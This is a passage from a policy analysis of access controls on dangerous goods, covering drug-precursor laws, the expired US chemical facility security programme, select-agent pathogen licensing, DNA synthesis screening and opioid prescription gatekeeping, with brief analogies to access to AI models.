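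The evidence on prices is less settled. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues include in their review, found that the state laws raised methamphetamine prices by 30 to 55 per cent, depending on the distance from the Mexican border. It also found that switching to Mexican supply prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that would otherwise have occurred. The two studies disagree about whether any price effect survived, but both suggest that imports were the reason the limits achieved less than they might have.

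Across 26 studies, Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 interventions effective: both closures of rogue companies, 5 of the 10 wholesale controls and 7 of the 25 retail controls. The retail count may be too high, because the evidence for the rules in Oregon and Mississippi consists mainly of falls in lab seizures, which also fell elsewhere while drug use stayed the same. The failures had three common causes: the rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, they affected only small operations, or suppliers found new sources and routes.

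Wholesale controls have an advantage over retail purchase limits, which have to work on every customer. Making these precursors takes a large industrial process, so few places make them, and closing one can affect thousands of producers at once.

Drug markets don't always recover from such controls, though. In 2006 the United States restricted a chemical used to process cocaine. The chemical was a direct substitute for one already controlled, and US production and exports of it had surged in the preceding years. After the new rule, cocaine's price doubled and the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent, with little or no recovery in the five to eight years that researchers followed. Regulators had apparently restricted the substitute that producers now depended on. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, and it relies on changes over time in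 national data, so something else that happened in 2006 could explain part of the fall.

Controls can also change who runs a market without shrinking it. The Czech Republic tightened its pharmacy rules in 2009, when small producers supplied most of the country's methamphetamine. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no clear effect on total arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but found that organised crime became more involved.

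People with colds have to show identification to buy pseudoephedrine or settle for another medicine. The usual replacement works less well as a nasal decongestant, according to research cited in *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study from Western Australia. Oregon went further in 2006 by requiring a prescription, and Mississippi did the same in 2010. Dobkin and colleagues did not estimate the burden on legitimate buyers and shops, so we can't tell from their results whether the limits were worthwhile overall.

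### A security programme that expired

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards was a US programme to stop terrorists from stealing or sabotaging dangerous chemicals. It covered more than 300 chemicals, and facilities that held them had to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). High-risk facilities also had to carry out a security plan, admit inspectors and have staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

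Congress had authorised the programme only for a limited time. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). An objection in the Senate blocked the bill on July 26, and the authority expired on July 28. Quartz reported that a senator with reservations would support renewal if the Senate also approved his plan to score proposed programmes for duplication.

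The lapse immediately ended CISA's power to demand reports, inspect sites or enforce security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. The agency had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month. Within four months, it estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired chemicals that needed protection, Chemistry World reported. It could only estimate because it no longer received the reports it needed to locate the chemicals.

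Six months into the lapse, CISA estimated that 54,000 people had missed a watchlist check, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*. That equals six months of checks at the earlier rate of 9,000 people a month. An agency official thought the checks would probably have identified at least one known or suspected terrorist in that time. This is plausible but still a guess, since the programme had found only a little over 10 people with possible terrorist ties in its entire history.

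More than three years later, Congress has not restored the programme. *Chemical Security* (2026), a September report from Congress's audit agency, GAO, treats the programme as discontinued and high-risk facilities as responsible for their own security. They can still put up fences and hire guards, but they can't check employees against the terrorist watchlist, because only the government may do that. GAO recommended that CISA offer the checks to companies that want them. In May 2026, CISA was still exploring whether its remaining legal powers would allow this.

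GAO also found that CISA's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Some company representatives said that, as a result, they had less contact with CISA about security weaknesses and the experienced officials they used to call were gone.

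## Licensing laboratories and people to hold dangerous pathogens

Pathogen laboratories in the United States still go through the kind of background check that ended for chemical plants in 2023. They operate under licensed possession, in which the government vets the holder and the building as well as the purchase. Precursor laws apply mainly at the moment of sale, whereas licensed possession also requires a scientist who has kept a vial in the freezer for 20 years to have permission.

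### A mail order for plague bacteria

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbes. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that the supplier told Harris he had to run an established laboratory to open an account, so he faxed a false letterhead with his home address, and the supplier shipped the vials.

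Harris phoned to complain about the delay, and his account of the experiments he planned worried the staff, who alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Police found the unopened vials in his car. No law prohibited him from buying plague, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

In April 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous biological agents and regulate their transfer. The first list of "select agents" contained 42 agents and toxins. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received one had to register with CDC, but a laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to register if it never transferred it.

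### From shipments to possession

That gap became obvious in autumn 2001, when someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain, which was used in the letters. CDC knew only about laboratories that had registered to send or receive anthrax since 1997, so its list was probably incomplete.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, with a penalty of up to 10 years in prison. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, this offence doesn't depend on a list. The Act also barred certain people from possessing select agents. In June 2002 the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act extended the registration requirement, which had previously covered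 only transfers, to possession and use. It also required the agriculture department to draw up its own list of agents that threaten animals and plants.

### How a laboratory and its staff get approved

A university that wants to study plague must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. The university decides who has a legitimate need to handle the bacteria and submits their names and fingerprints. The FBI then carries out a security risk assessment of each person, and the programme grants or denies access.

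Much of the assessment is a search for reasons to exclude someone. The PATRIOT Act bars people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and people who have been involuntarily committed to a mental institution or found mentally unfit by a court. It bars nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Under the 2002 Act, the government can also exclude anyone whom an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

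Officials can answer most of these questions from a database, so two of them should usually reach the same answer. But a clean result is weak evidence of what the person intends to do, as is a clean passport check on someone who wants to use a cyber model.

At first the programme applied the same rules to every agent, which made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. A 2010 executive order therefore created Tier 1, with stricter rules for the agents with the greatest potential to cause mass casualties or economic devastation. A federal panel chose 13, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Ebola virus. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents need three physical barriers, an intrusion detection system and procedures for screening visitors. They must assess each worker's suitability before granting access, keep assessing it afterwards, and hold annual briefings on how to recognise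 and report suspicious behaviour.

All registered laboratories must keep inventories of the agents they store, and inspectors can compare the records with what is in the freezers. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration. The 2002 Act also provides for civil fines, originally up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution.

Germany passed no new biosecurity legislation after 2001 and relies instead on older safety laws, the first from 1900. Under these laws, scientists need certain qualifications and a state licence to work with dangerous pathogens. Germany thus vets scientists for competence, whereas the United States checks them for signs of criminality or disloyalty.

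### Refusals, losses and releases

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report, 230 institutions were registered in 2024, 52 per cent of them for Tier 1 agents. The programme had 8,902 active security risk assessments and denied access to 18 people. Dividing 18 by 8,902 wouldn't give a refusal rate, because most of the people with active assessments will have applied in earlier years. The small number of refusals could mean either that the check is lenient or that people who would fail it rarely apply.

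In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections and issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days. It referred 14 security matters to the FBI and did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

Laboratories also have to report thefts, losses and releases. A release can be an accident that exposes a worker to an agent, even if nothing escapes from the building. The table combines figures from Morse, the 2024 annual report, and a government record for 2020 that the advocacy group Judicial Watch (2022) published.

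| Period | Thefts reported | Losses reported | Releases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 0 | 88 | 639 |
| 2020 | 0 | 13 | 158 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 |

Most of the reported losses were harmless. Of the 88 between 2004 and 2010, investigators confirmed only one, a fungus that disappeared during shipment. The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it. In 2024, one laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight reports resulted from record-keeping problems. One release in 2020 made a worker ill, and none did in 2024.

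Reported releases rose from an average of about 91 a year in the first period to 273 in 2024, even though the programme had shrunk. At the end of 2012 it had more than 400 registered facilities and 13,000 approved people. As with diversion cases, the count alone can't show whether accidents have become more common or laboratories are reporting more of them.

The absence of reported thefts suggests that no vials have been stolen, but it is weaker evidence that no one has taken microbes from them. Bacteria multiply, so a worker might take a trace of a culture without changing the inventory.

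### The insider

The FBI concluded that an insider had sent the anthrax letters. In 2008 it named Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone.

Investigators found several unusual genetic variants of the anthrax bacterium in the letters and linked them to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence, so its finding neither confirms nor refutes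 the case against Ivins. A 2026 review, *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, still describes the attack as a suspected insider crime.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, licensed possession has a serious weakness, because he had government clearance and a genuine reason to work with anthrax. The barred categories work well for people like convicted felons, but they don't cover a respected researcher with a clean record who later decides to do harm. The contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview posed a similar problem because it was also genuine.

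According to Morse, evidence that the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory played an important part in the design of the Tier 1 rules. Continuing assessments and annual briefings are meant to detect changes in a person after approval. Insider attacks are so rare that it is hard to know whether these measures work. If an insider would attack once every 20 years on average without them, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no attack in any given 20 years, so a long quiet period would be only weak evidence that the measures had helped.

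Trusted laboratories can also leak pathogens by accident. In May 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, which had been sending out live spores for about a decade. Staff had used radiation to kill the spores, but some survived and the follow-up tests missed them. The shipments reached dozens of laboratories in the United States and several other countries, although nobody is known to have fallen ill.

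The select agent rules don't apply to dead anthrax, so a laboratory could receive it without registering. The rules therefore depended on someone correctly deciding that the material was no longer dangerous. At Dugway that decision was wrong, and background checks on staff could not have prevented the error.

### The cost to research

In surveys of researchers working with select agents in 2004 and 2005, over 20 per cent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent said they had used research money for security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the security risk assessment the most effective part of the rules.

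Many of them also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could have kept him from the military career he wanted.

Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the effect on research. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws, leaving out reviews and other papers that the rules wouldn't affect. They compared these counts with the funding recorded in two research grant databases, and did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't a select agent, as a comparison. Morse gives their results, which can be used to calculate the change in cost per paper.

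| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the new laws can't have caused the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If costs would otherwise have risen at the same rate for all three, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

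That is a big assumption, because funding for select agent research rose after the attacks and new grants take time to produce papers. Output per dollar might have fallen for a while even without new rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities also expected scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

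The laws did not drive scientists out of the field as a whole. The number of papers published each year increased markedly, and new researchers entered, though many didn't stay. International collaboration declined in research on anthrax but not on Ebola. In interviews, scientists said that the rules on transferring organisms and entering laboratories had slowed collaboration, particularly with foreign partners.

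The number of papers per dollar also doesn't show what happened to material that scientists gave up. Some curators reportedly destroyed their collections of microbes rather than register them. The programme tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, but nobody knows how many were lost or how many would have been lost anyway for lack of money.

### When DNA can be ordered instead

Many select agents occur in nature, where someone with microbiological training might be able to find them. Licensing their possession therefore controls only one possible source. It should work best for viruses like smallpox that no longer circulate, but synthetic DNA could become another source of those viruses.

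In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and commercially available pieces of DNA. Virologists already knew this was possible in principle, but Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, argue that the experiment changed the policy debate because the scientists had not needed access to a laboratory's stock of virus.

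The select agent rules cover the genomes of certain listed viruses, so making or holding that DNA requires government authorisation. This requirement only helps if the company making the DNA recognises what a customer has ordered, and turning even a complete genome into a usable weapon would take much more work.

In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* used an invented company to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London, after taking scientific advice to make sure the fragment was harmless. Harris had bought plague bacteria through a similar deception in 1995. The select agent programme had since given suppliers of live pathogens a register of approved laboratories, but DNA companies had no equivalent.

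Companies that screen DNA orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with known sequences, including those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a human expert usually decides whether the match is meaningful, and the company investigates who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

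This expert review is expensive, especially relative to the falling price of DNA. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have caught fewer dangerous sequences. Critics said many companies already screened more effectively, and the proposal's backers withdrew it within months. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which set common standards for screening orders and customers. Shared standards also make it harder for a customer refused by one supplier to find another that will accept the order.

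### The 2026 American policy and the European proposal

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which covers DNA and RNA. Under the 2024 policy that preceded it, suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and the federal health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Laboratories with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from suppliers on that list.

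NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers qualify under the policy only if they screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

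The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. This resembles the hardware lock that Shevlane mentioned. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the requirement doesn't apply to machines already in use. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not obliged, to buy old machines back, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy.

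Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but criticised the exemption for shorter sequences, because a customer could divide an order among several suppliers. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church had proposed addressing a version of this problem with a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different companies.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier in the US market to screen. Bills in both chambers would partly achieve this, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation.

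The public list of approved suppliers helps honest researchers find one, but it may also help malicious customers, because it shows which companies aren't on it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The goals are that more than 80 per cent of providers screen both orders and customers, that 90 per cent recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that a malicious customer can't easily tell which providers might let an order through.

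The European Commission proposed broader rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen, whoever their customers are. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. The United Kingdom has published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers.

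China has no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they follow its standards. American customers account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of worldwide purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

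## Prescription drugs, professional gatekeepers and the opioid crisis

The US government can check everyone who works with plague or anthrax because there are only about 9,000 of them. It could not do the same for the tens of millions of Americans who take a prescribed opioid in a given year, so states license doctors and pharmacists to decide case by case. This delegated judgement suits a drug like oxycodone because no official could list exactly which patients need it, but it also makes access depend on people who can be misled, overworked or paid to say yes.

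The opioid crisis showed how badly such a system can fail. According to *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, deaths attributed to prescription opioids rose from 6,500 in 1999 to 17,500 in 2011 and then stayed fairly stable. Deaths from illicit opioids, at first mainly heroin and later illegally made fentanyl, reached 36,359 in 2019. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (Powell, 2025) reports that more than 107,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2023 and that over 75 per cent of those deaths involved opioids.

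### How the closed system let the pills through

The DEA's "closed system" begins with manufacturing. Each year the agency sets a national production quota for every Schedule I and II drug. It bases the quota on estimated medical need, which it judges partly from past prescribing, so it can mistake a surge in careless prescribing for a surge in need. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the DEA had raised the oxycodone quota by nearly 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013. The SUPPORT Act of 2018 requires the agency to estimate diversion when it sets quotas for five opioids. The American Hospital Association describes a proposed rule under which those estimates would draw on overdose deaths and rates of abuse.

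Wholesalers must report suspicious orders to the DEA, meaning orders that are unusually large or frequent or that depart from a pharmacy's normal pattern. McKesson, one of the largest wholesalers, filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious, according to the Justice Department. The company paid $150 million in 2017 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders there and elsewhere.

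Besides those reports, the DEA receives delivery records from manufacturers and distributors, which show how many pain pills each pharmacy bought and from whom. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) reports that oxycodone sales per person nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2010. Outsiders could trace those sales to particular companies only after *The Washington Post* won a court order to release the database, but the DEA had a largely complete record of these sales while the system was failing.

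Much of what doctors knew about OxyContin came from its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, which launched the drug in January 1996. OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone. Each pill held enough for 12 hours of pain relief, and anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how Purdue promoted the drug to family doctors for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, falsely claiming that it was less prone to abuse than other opioids. Revenue from OxyContin grew from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2007 Purdue paid more than $600 million in fines for misleading advertising. Doctors who believed Purdue's sales representatives could prescribe OxyContin in good faith, so checking doctors' licences more carefully would not have solved the problem.

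Almost everyone who could have stopped a sale also earned money from it. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies earned more when they sold more pills, and doctors who charged by the visit earned more from patients who had to return every month. A gatekeeper may still refuse a request out of conscience or fear of punishment, but approving it brings certain and immediate income, whereas the DEA might take years to act. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they charge for the access they grant.

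### Why three copies of a prescription kept OxyContin out

When Purdue launched OxyContin, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to write prescriptions for Schedule II drugs on a state-issued triplicate form. The doctor kept one copy, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency, which used the forms to look for irregular prescribing.

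The forms deterred doctors, who had to buy them, fill in extra details and store copies for years. In 2001 only 57.6 per cent of California's physicians requested the forms, so the rest could not prescribe Schedule II opioids. Doctors also disliked the idea of officials questioning their treatment of pain. Both complaints came up in Purdue's focus groups before the launch, as Alpert and colleagues found in unsealed court documents.

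That research affected Purdue's marketing. The researchers predicted that doctors in these states would write too few prescriptions to justify a separate campaign, and advised Purdue to promote OxyContin only to doctors elsewhere. The difference in marketing persisted because Purdue's sales force concentrated on doctors who already prescribed the most opioids. All five states had dropped their triplicate forms by 2004, but between 2013 and 2016 doctors in the other states still received 44 to 71 per cent more per head of population in OxyContin-related payments, such as meals and travel.

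Alpert and colleagues used the five states to estimate what OxyContin's launch did to overdose deaths. Their method is the same kind of comparison as in the study of cold-medicine limits:

effect = change in death rate in other states − change in death rate in triplicate states

The subtraction removes the effect of national trends, such as changing attitudes to pain. Before 1996 the two groups had similar trends, though the triplicate states had a higher death rate. Within a few years of OxyContin's launch, the triplicate states had a lower death rate than the others. By 2000, distributors were supplying more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states.

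| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in other states | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

From 1996 to 2017 the other states averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that this rate would have been 4.21 deaths (34 per cent) lower if those states had been triplicate states at the launch. For opioid overdoses alone, they estimate that the rate would have been 3.16 deaths (45 per cent) lower than the actual 6.98.

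Alpert and colleagues conclude that triplicate forms mattered mainly because they were in force when Purdue decided where to send its sales force. Indiana and Michigan had also used the forms but abolished them in 1994, and their overdose deaths later followed almost the same path as those in states that had never had them. If the forms had left doctors with lasting cautious habits, Indiana and Michigan should have done better. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what the forms would achieve on their own, and a state that introduced them today would not get the same benefit.

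### How far to trust the estimate

Only five states used triplicate forms, and something else about the four largest, California, Texas, New York and Illinois, might have protected them. Alpert and colleagues compared these four with the four largest other states, looked only at big cities, and controlled for later opioid policies. The gap remained each time. They also treated other sets of five states as if they had used triplicate forms, and found none with such slow growth in deaths in all three periods.

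Doctors didn't need the triplicate form for most products containing hydrocodone, another widely prescribed opioid, because those products were then in Schedule III. If doctors in the triplicate states had been generally reluctant to prescribe opioids, hydrocodone supply should have been lower there too, but supply per person was almost identical in the two groups of states throughout the period.

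The results for later years are less reliable, because fentanyl spread through the eastern United States before it reached much of the West, and California and Texas account for much of the triplicate population. The estimate still holds when each region is allowed its own trend, which addresses part of this problem, and the gap had opened long before fentanyl arrived. Another weakness is that nobody has state-by-state figures for Purdue's marketing at the launch, so the evidence for the marketing explanation comes from Purdue's plans, its payments nearly two decades later and the experience of two former triplicate states.

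The main published critique, *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, goes further and calls the evidence largely uninformative about OxyContin's role. It argues that OxyContin contributed only as part of a broad rise in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. The hydrocodone comparison is good evidence against the idea that this broad rise explains the gap between the states. The critique is stronger against Alpert and colleagues' estimate that OxyContin explains 79 per cent of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996. That estimate uses differences between states to infer what would have happened in a country without OxyContin, where another company might have marketed a similar drug.

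Arteaga and Barone also link the marketing of OxyContin to later harm, using a different research design. Their design relies on the fact that Purdue first promoted the drug for cancer pain, intending to expand from there. The 34 per cent estimate might be too high or too low, but it's hard to explain the whole difference without OxyContin.

### Pill mills, doctor shopping and the medicine cabinet

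Some doctors barely exercised judgement. A pill mill is a clinic that supplies opioids to almost anyone who pays, usually after a token examination. Florida had so many that by 2010 it had 98 of the 100 US doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices, according to the CDC. People travelled to the clinics from other states, and dealers paid some of them to pose as patients.

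Florida began requiring pain clinics to register in 2010. In 2011 it banned most doctors from dispensing the stronger opioids themselves, so they could no longer profit from selling the pills they prescribed. The police and the DEA also raided clinics. Between 2010 and 2012 the state's death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by 52 per cent, and its total overdose deaths by about 17 per cent. Purdue changed OxyContin's formula during the same period, so the new laws don't explain the whole fall, but it was much larger than any effect of the cold-medicine limits on methamphetamine use.

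Doctor shoppers deceive honest gatekeepers by visiting several doctors who don't know about one another. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers" in the United States*, looked for them in pharmacy records from 2008. They identified a group, 0.7 per cent of opioid buyers, who had obtained an average of 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers and received about 4 per cent of the opioids dispensed by weight. The records don't show what anyone did with the pills, so some of these buyers may have been seriously ill people with several specialists.

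Sharing is more ordinary and much harder to police. In one recent round of the national drug survey, 43.7 per cent of people who had misused a prescription pain reliever said they got it from a doctor, clinic, hospital or pharmacy, and 49.9 per cent from a friend, relative, dealer or stranger, according to Filter's *SAMHSA’s National Drug Use Survey Continues to Be Weird About Fentanyl*. When young adults in the 2009–2014 rounds got opioids free from a friend or relative, that person had got them from a single doctor in 69 per cent of cases, and both the doctor and the pharmacist may have followed every rule.

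The 2025 survey's estimate that 2 per cent of people misuse prescription opioids and the DEA's estimate that less than 1 per cent of oxycodone and hydrocodone is diverted can both be correct. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, pharmacies dispense 200,000 opioid pills a year and 200 residents, or 2 per cent, misuse them. Half of those residents take too much of their own medicine, which involves no diversion. The other 100 each take ten pills from somebody else, a total of 1,000 pills, or 0.5 per cent of the supply.

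The DEA's estimates also probably miss a lot of diversion, because the agency relies on signs such as reported thefts and suspicious patterns in prescription records. Neither would reveal a grandmother who gives her grandson two leftover tablets. The DEA's rate is more safely treated as an estimate of detectable diversion than of all diversion. Even a complete estimate would not measure how much harm each pill did.

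### Monitoring databases and the duty to check them

Electronic databases have replaced triplicate forms. When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it reports the prescription to the state's prescription drug monitoring programme. A doctor can then look up a new patient and see, for example, that four other doctors have prescribed the patient oxycodone this month.

At first, most states let doctors decide whether to check a patient's record in the state's prescription database. Alpert and colleagues cite research showing that these voluntary databases had little effect on prescribing, whereas prescribing fell where the law required doctors to check. One likely reason is that the records exposed doctor shoppers. Alpert and colleagues also cite work that attributes a large part of the fall to hassle, because a doctor who has to log in and search before prescribing an opioid may choose another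 treatment.

The difference between information and hassle matters to patients because information should reduce prescriptions mainly for people with suspicious records, while hassle can reduce them for anyone. A regulator who wants a small reduction in all opioid prescribing might accept that, but hassle is a poor way to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. A database also does little to prevent sharing at home, since a person who gives pills away has the same record as a person who takes them.

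Deaths also did not fall quickly when prescribing improved. *Opioid Prescribing Behaviors*, an analysis of monitoring data from 11 states, found that indicators of risky prescribing declined between 2010 and 2016. Over the same years, national deaths involving common prescription opioids such as morphine and oxycodone rose, despite a dip between 2011 and 2013. Misclassification may explain part of the rise, because toxicologists can mistake heroin for morphine after death. People were also dying from combinations of prescribed opioids, heroin and illegally made fentanyl, and many users had by then moved to non-prescribed drugs.

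### What users took after OxyContin changed

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pills whole could keep taking them as before, but people who snorted or injected them lost their usual supply. Misuse of OxyContin fell, and researchers could then study what replaced it.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that national heroin deaths, which had been stable, began to rise in the month OxyContin was reformulated. Alpert, Powell and Pacula, in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher before the reformulation. This link could account for as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. On this evidence, the introduction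 of a safer pill pushed people towards heroin, a more dangerous drug of unknown strength.

Later research suggests that some users switched to another prescription opioid before moving to heroin. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, followed sales of Opana ER, another high-dose, slow-release opioid that people could still crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin was reformulated, which offset about 41 per cent of the decline in OxyContin use. The increase was concentrated in states where OxyContin use had been high. In February 2012 Opana's manufacturer introduced a crush-resistant version, and the states that had turned to Opana then saw a further move to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that without the switch to Opana, growth in heroin deaths up to 2016 would have been as much as 33 per cent lower.

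The new Opana pill was hard to crush, but people could still dissolve and inject it. Within a year, an HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, infected 181 people, most of whom had injected the drug. The manufacturer withdrew Opana ER in 2017 after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked it to.

Zhang and Guth reject much more of the original account. They point out that OxyContin was only 3 per cent of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20 per cent of the supply after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. They calculate that generic oxycodone replaced 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales in cities with high OxyContin misuse. Once they account for exposure to generics, OxyContin exposure no longer predicts later heroin deaths. They also find that the reformulation had no overall effect on opioid or heroin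 deaths. When they leave generics out, they reproduce the earlier studies' result.

That is a serious objection, because earlier researchers could not distinguish generic oxycodone from OxyContin in the national data. But Zhang and Guth's measure is also imprecise. They estimate local exposure by combining local sales with statewide survey answers about misuse of OxyContin and of Percocet, a brand that contains oxycodone. Places with a lot of one drug may well have had a lot of the other, so it is hard to say which led people to heroin. Zhang and Guth also emphasise that the rise in heroin deaths was not statistically significant until 2012, which fits Graham and colleagues' finding of a second move to heroin after the change to Opana.

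The disagreement is therefore about how many people went straight to heroin and how many moved to another prescription opioid first. Users who switch to generic oxycodone stay within the closed system, where the DEA can see the sales and regulators can intervene, while those who switch to heroin leave it. Methamphetamine producers had found the next uncontrolled source each time Congress restricted one form of ephedrine, and opioid users similarly had several other products to choose from. Changing all high-dose, slow-release opioids at once would have closed off the switch to another prescription opioid, but perhaps led more people to switch to heroin.

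### Patients who lost access

A doctor who prescribes too freely can lose a licence or go to prison, while a doctor who refuses a patient in severe pain rarely faces a penalty. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court reduced this imbalance a little by ruling that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorised. Doctors still have a strong incentive to refuse, particularly when the patient is a stranger.

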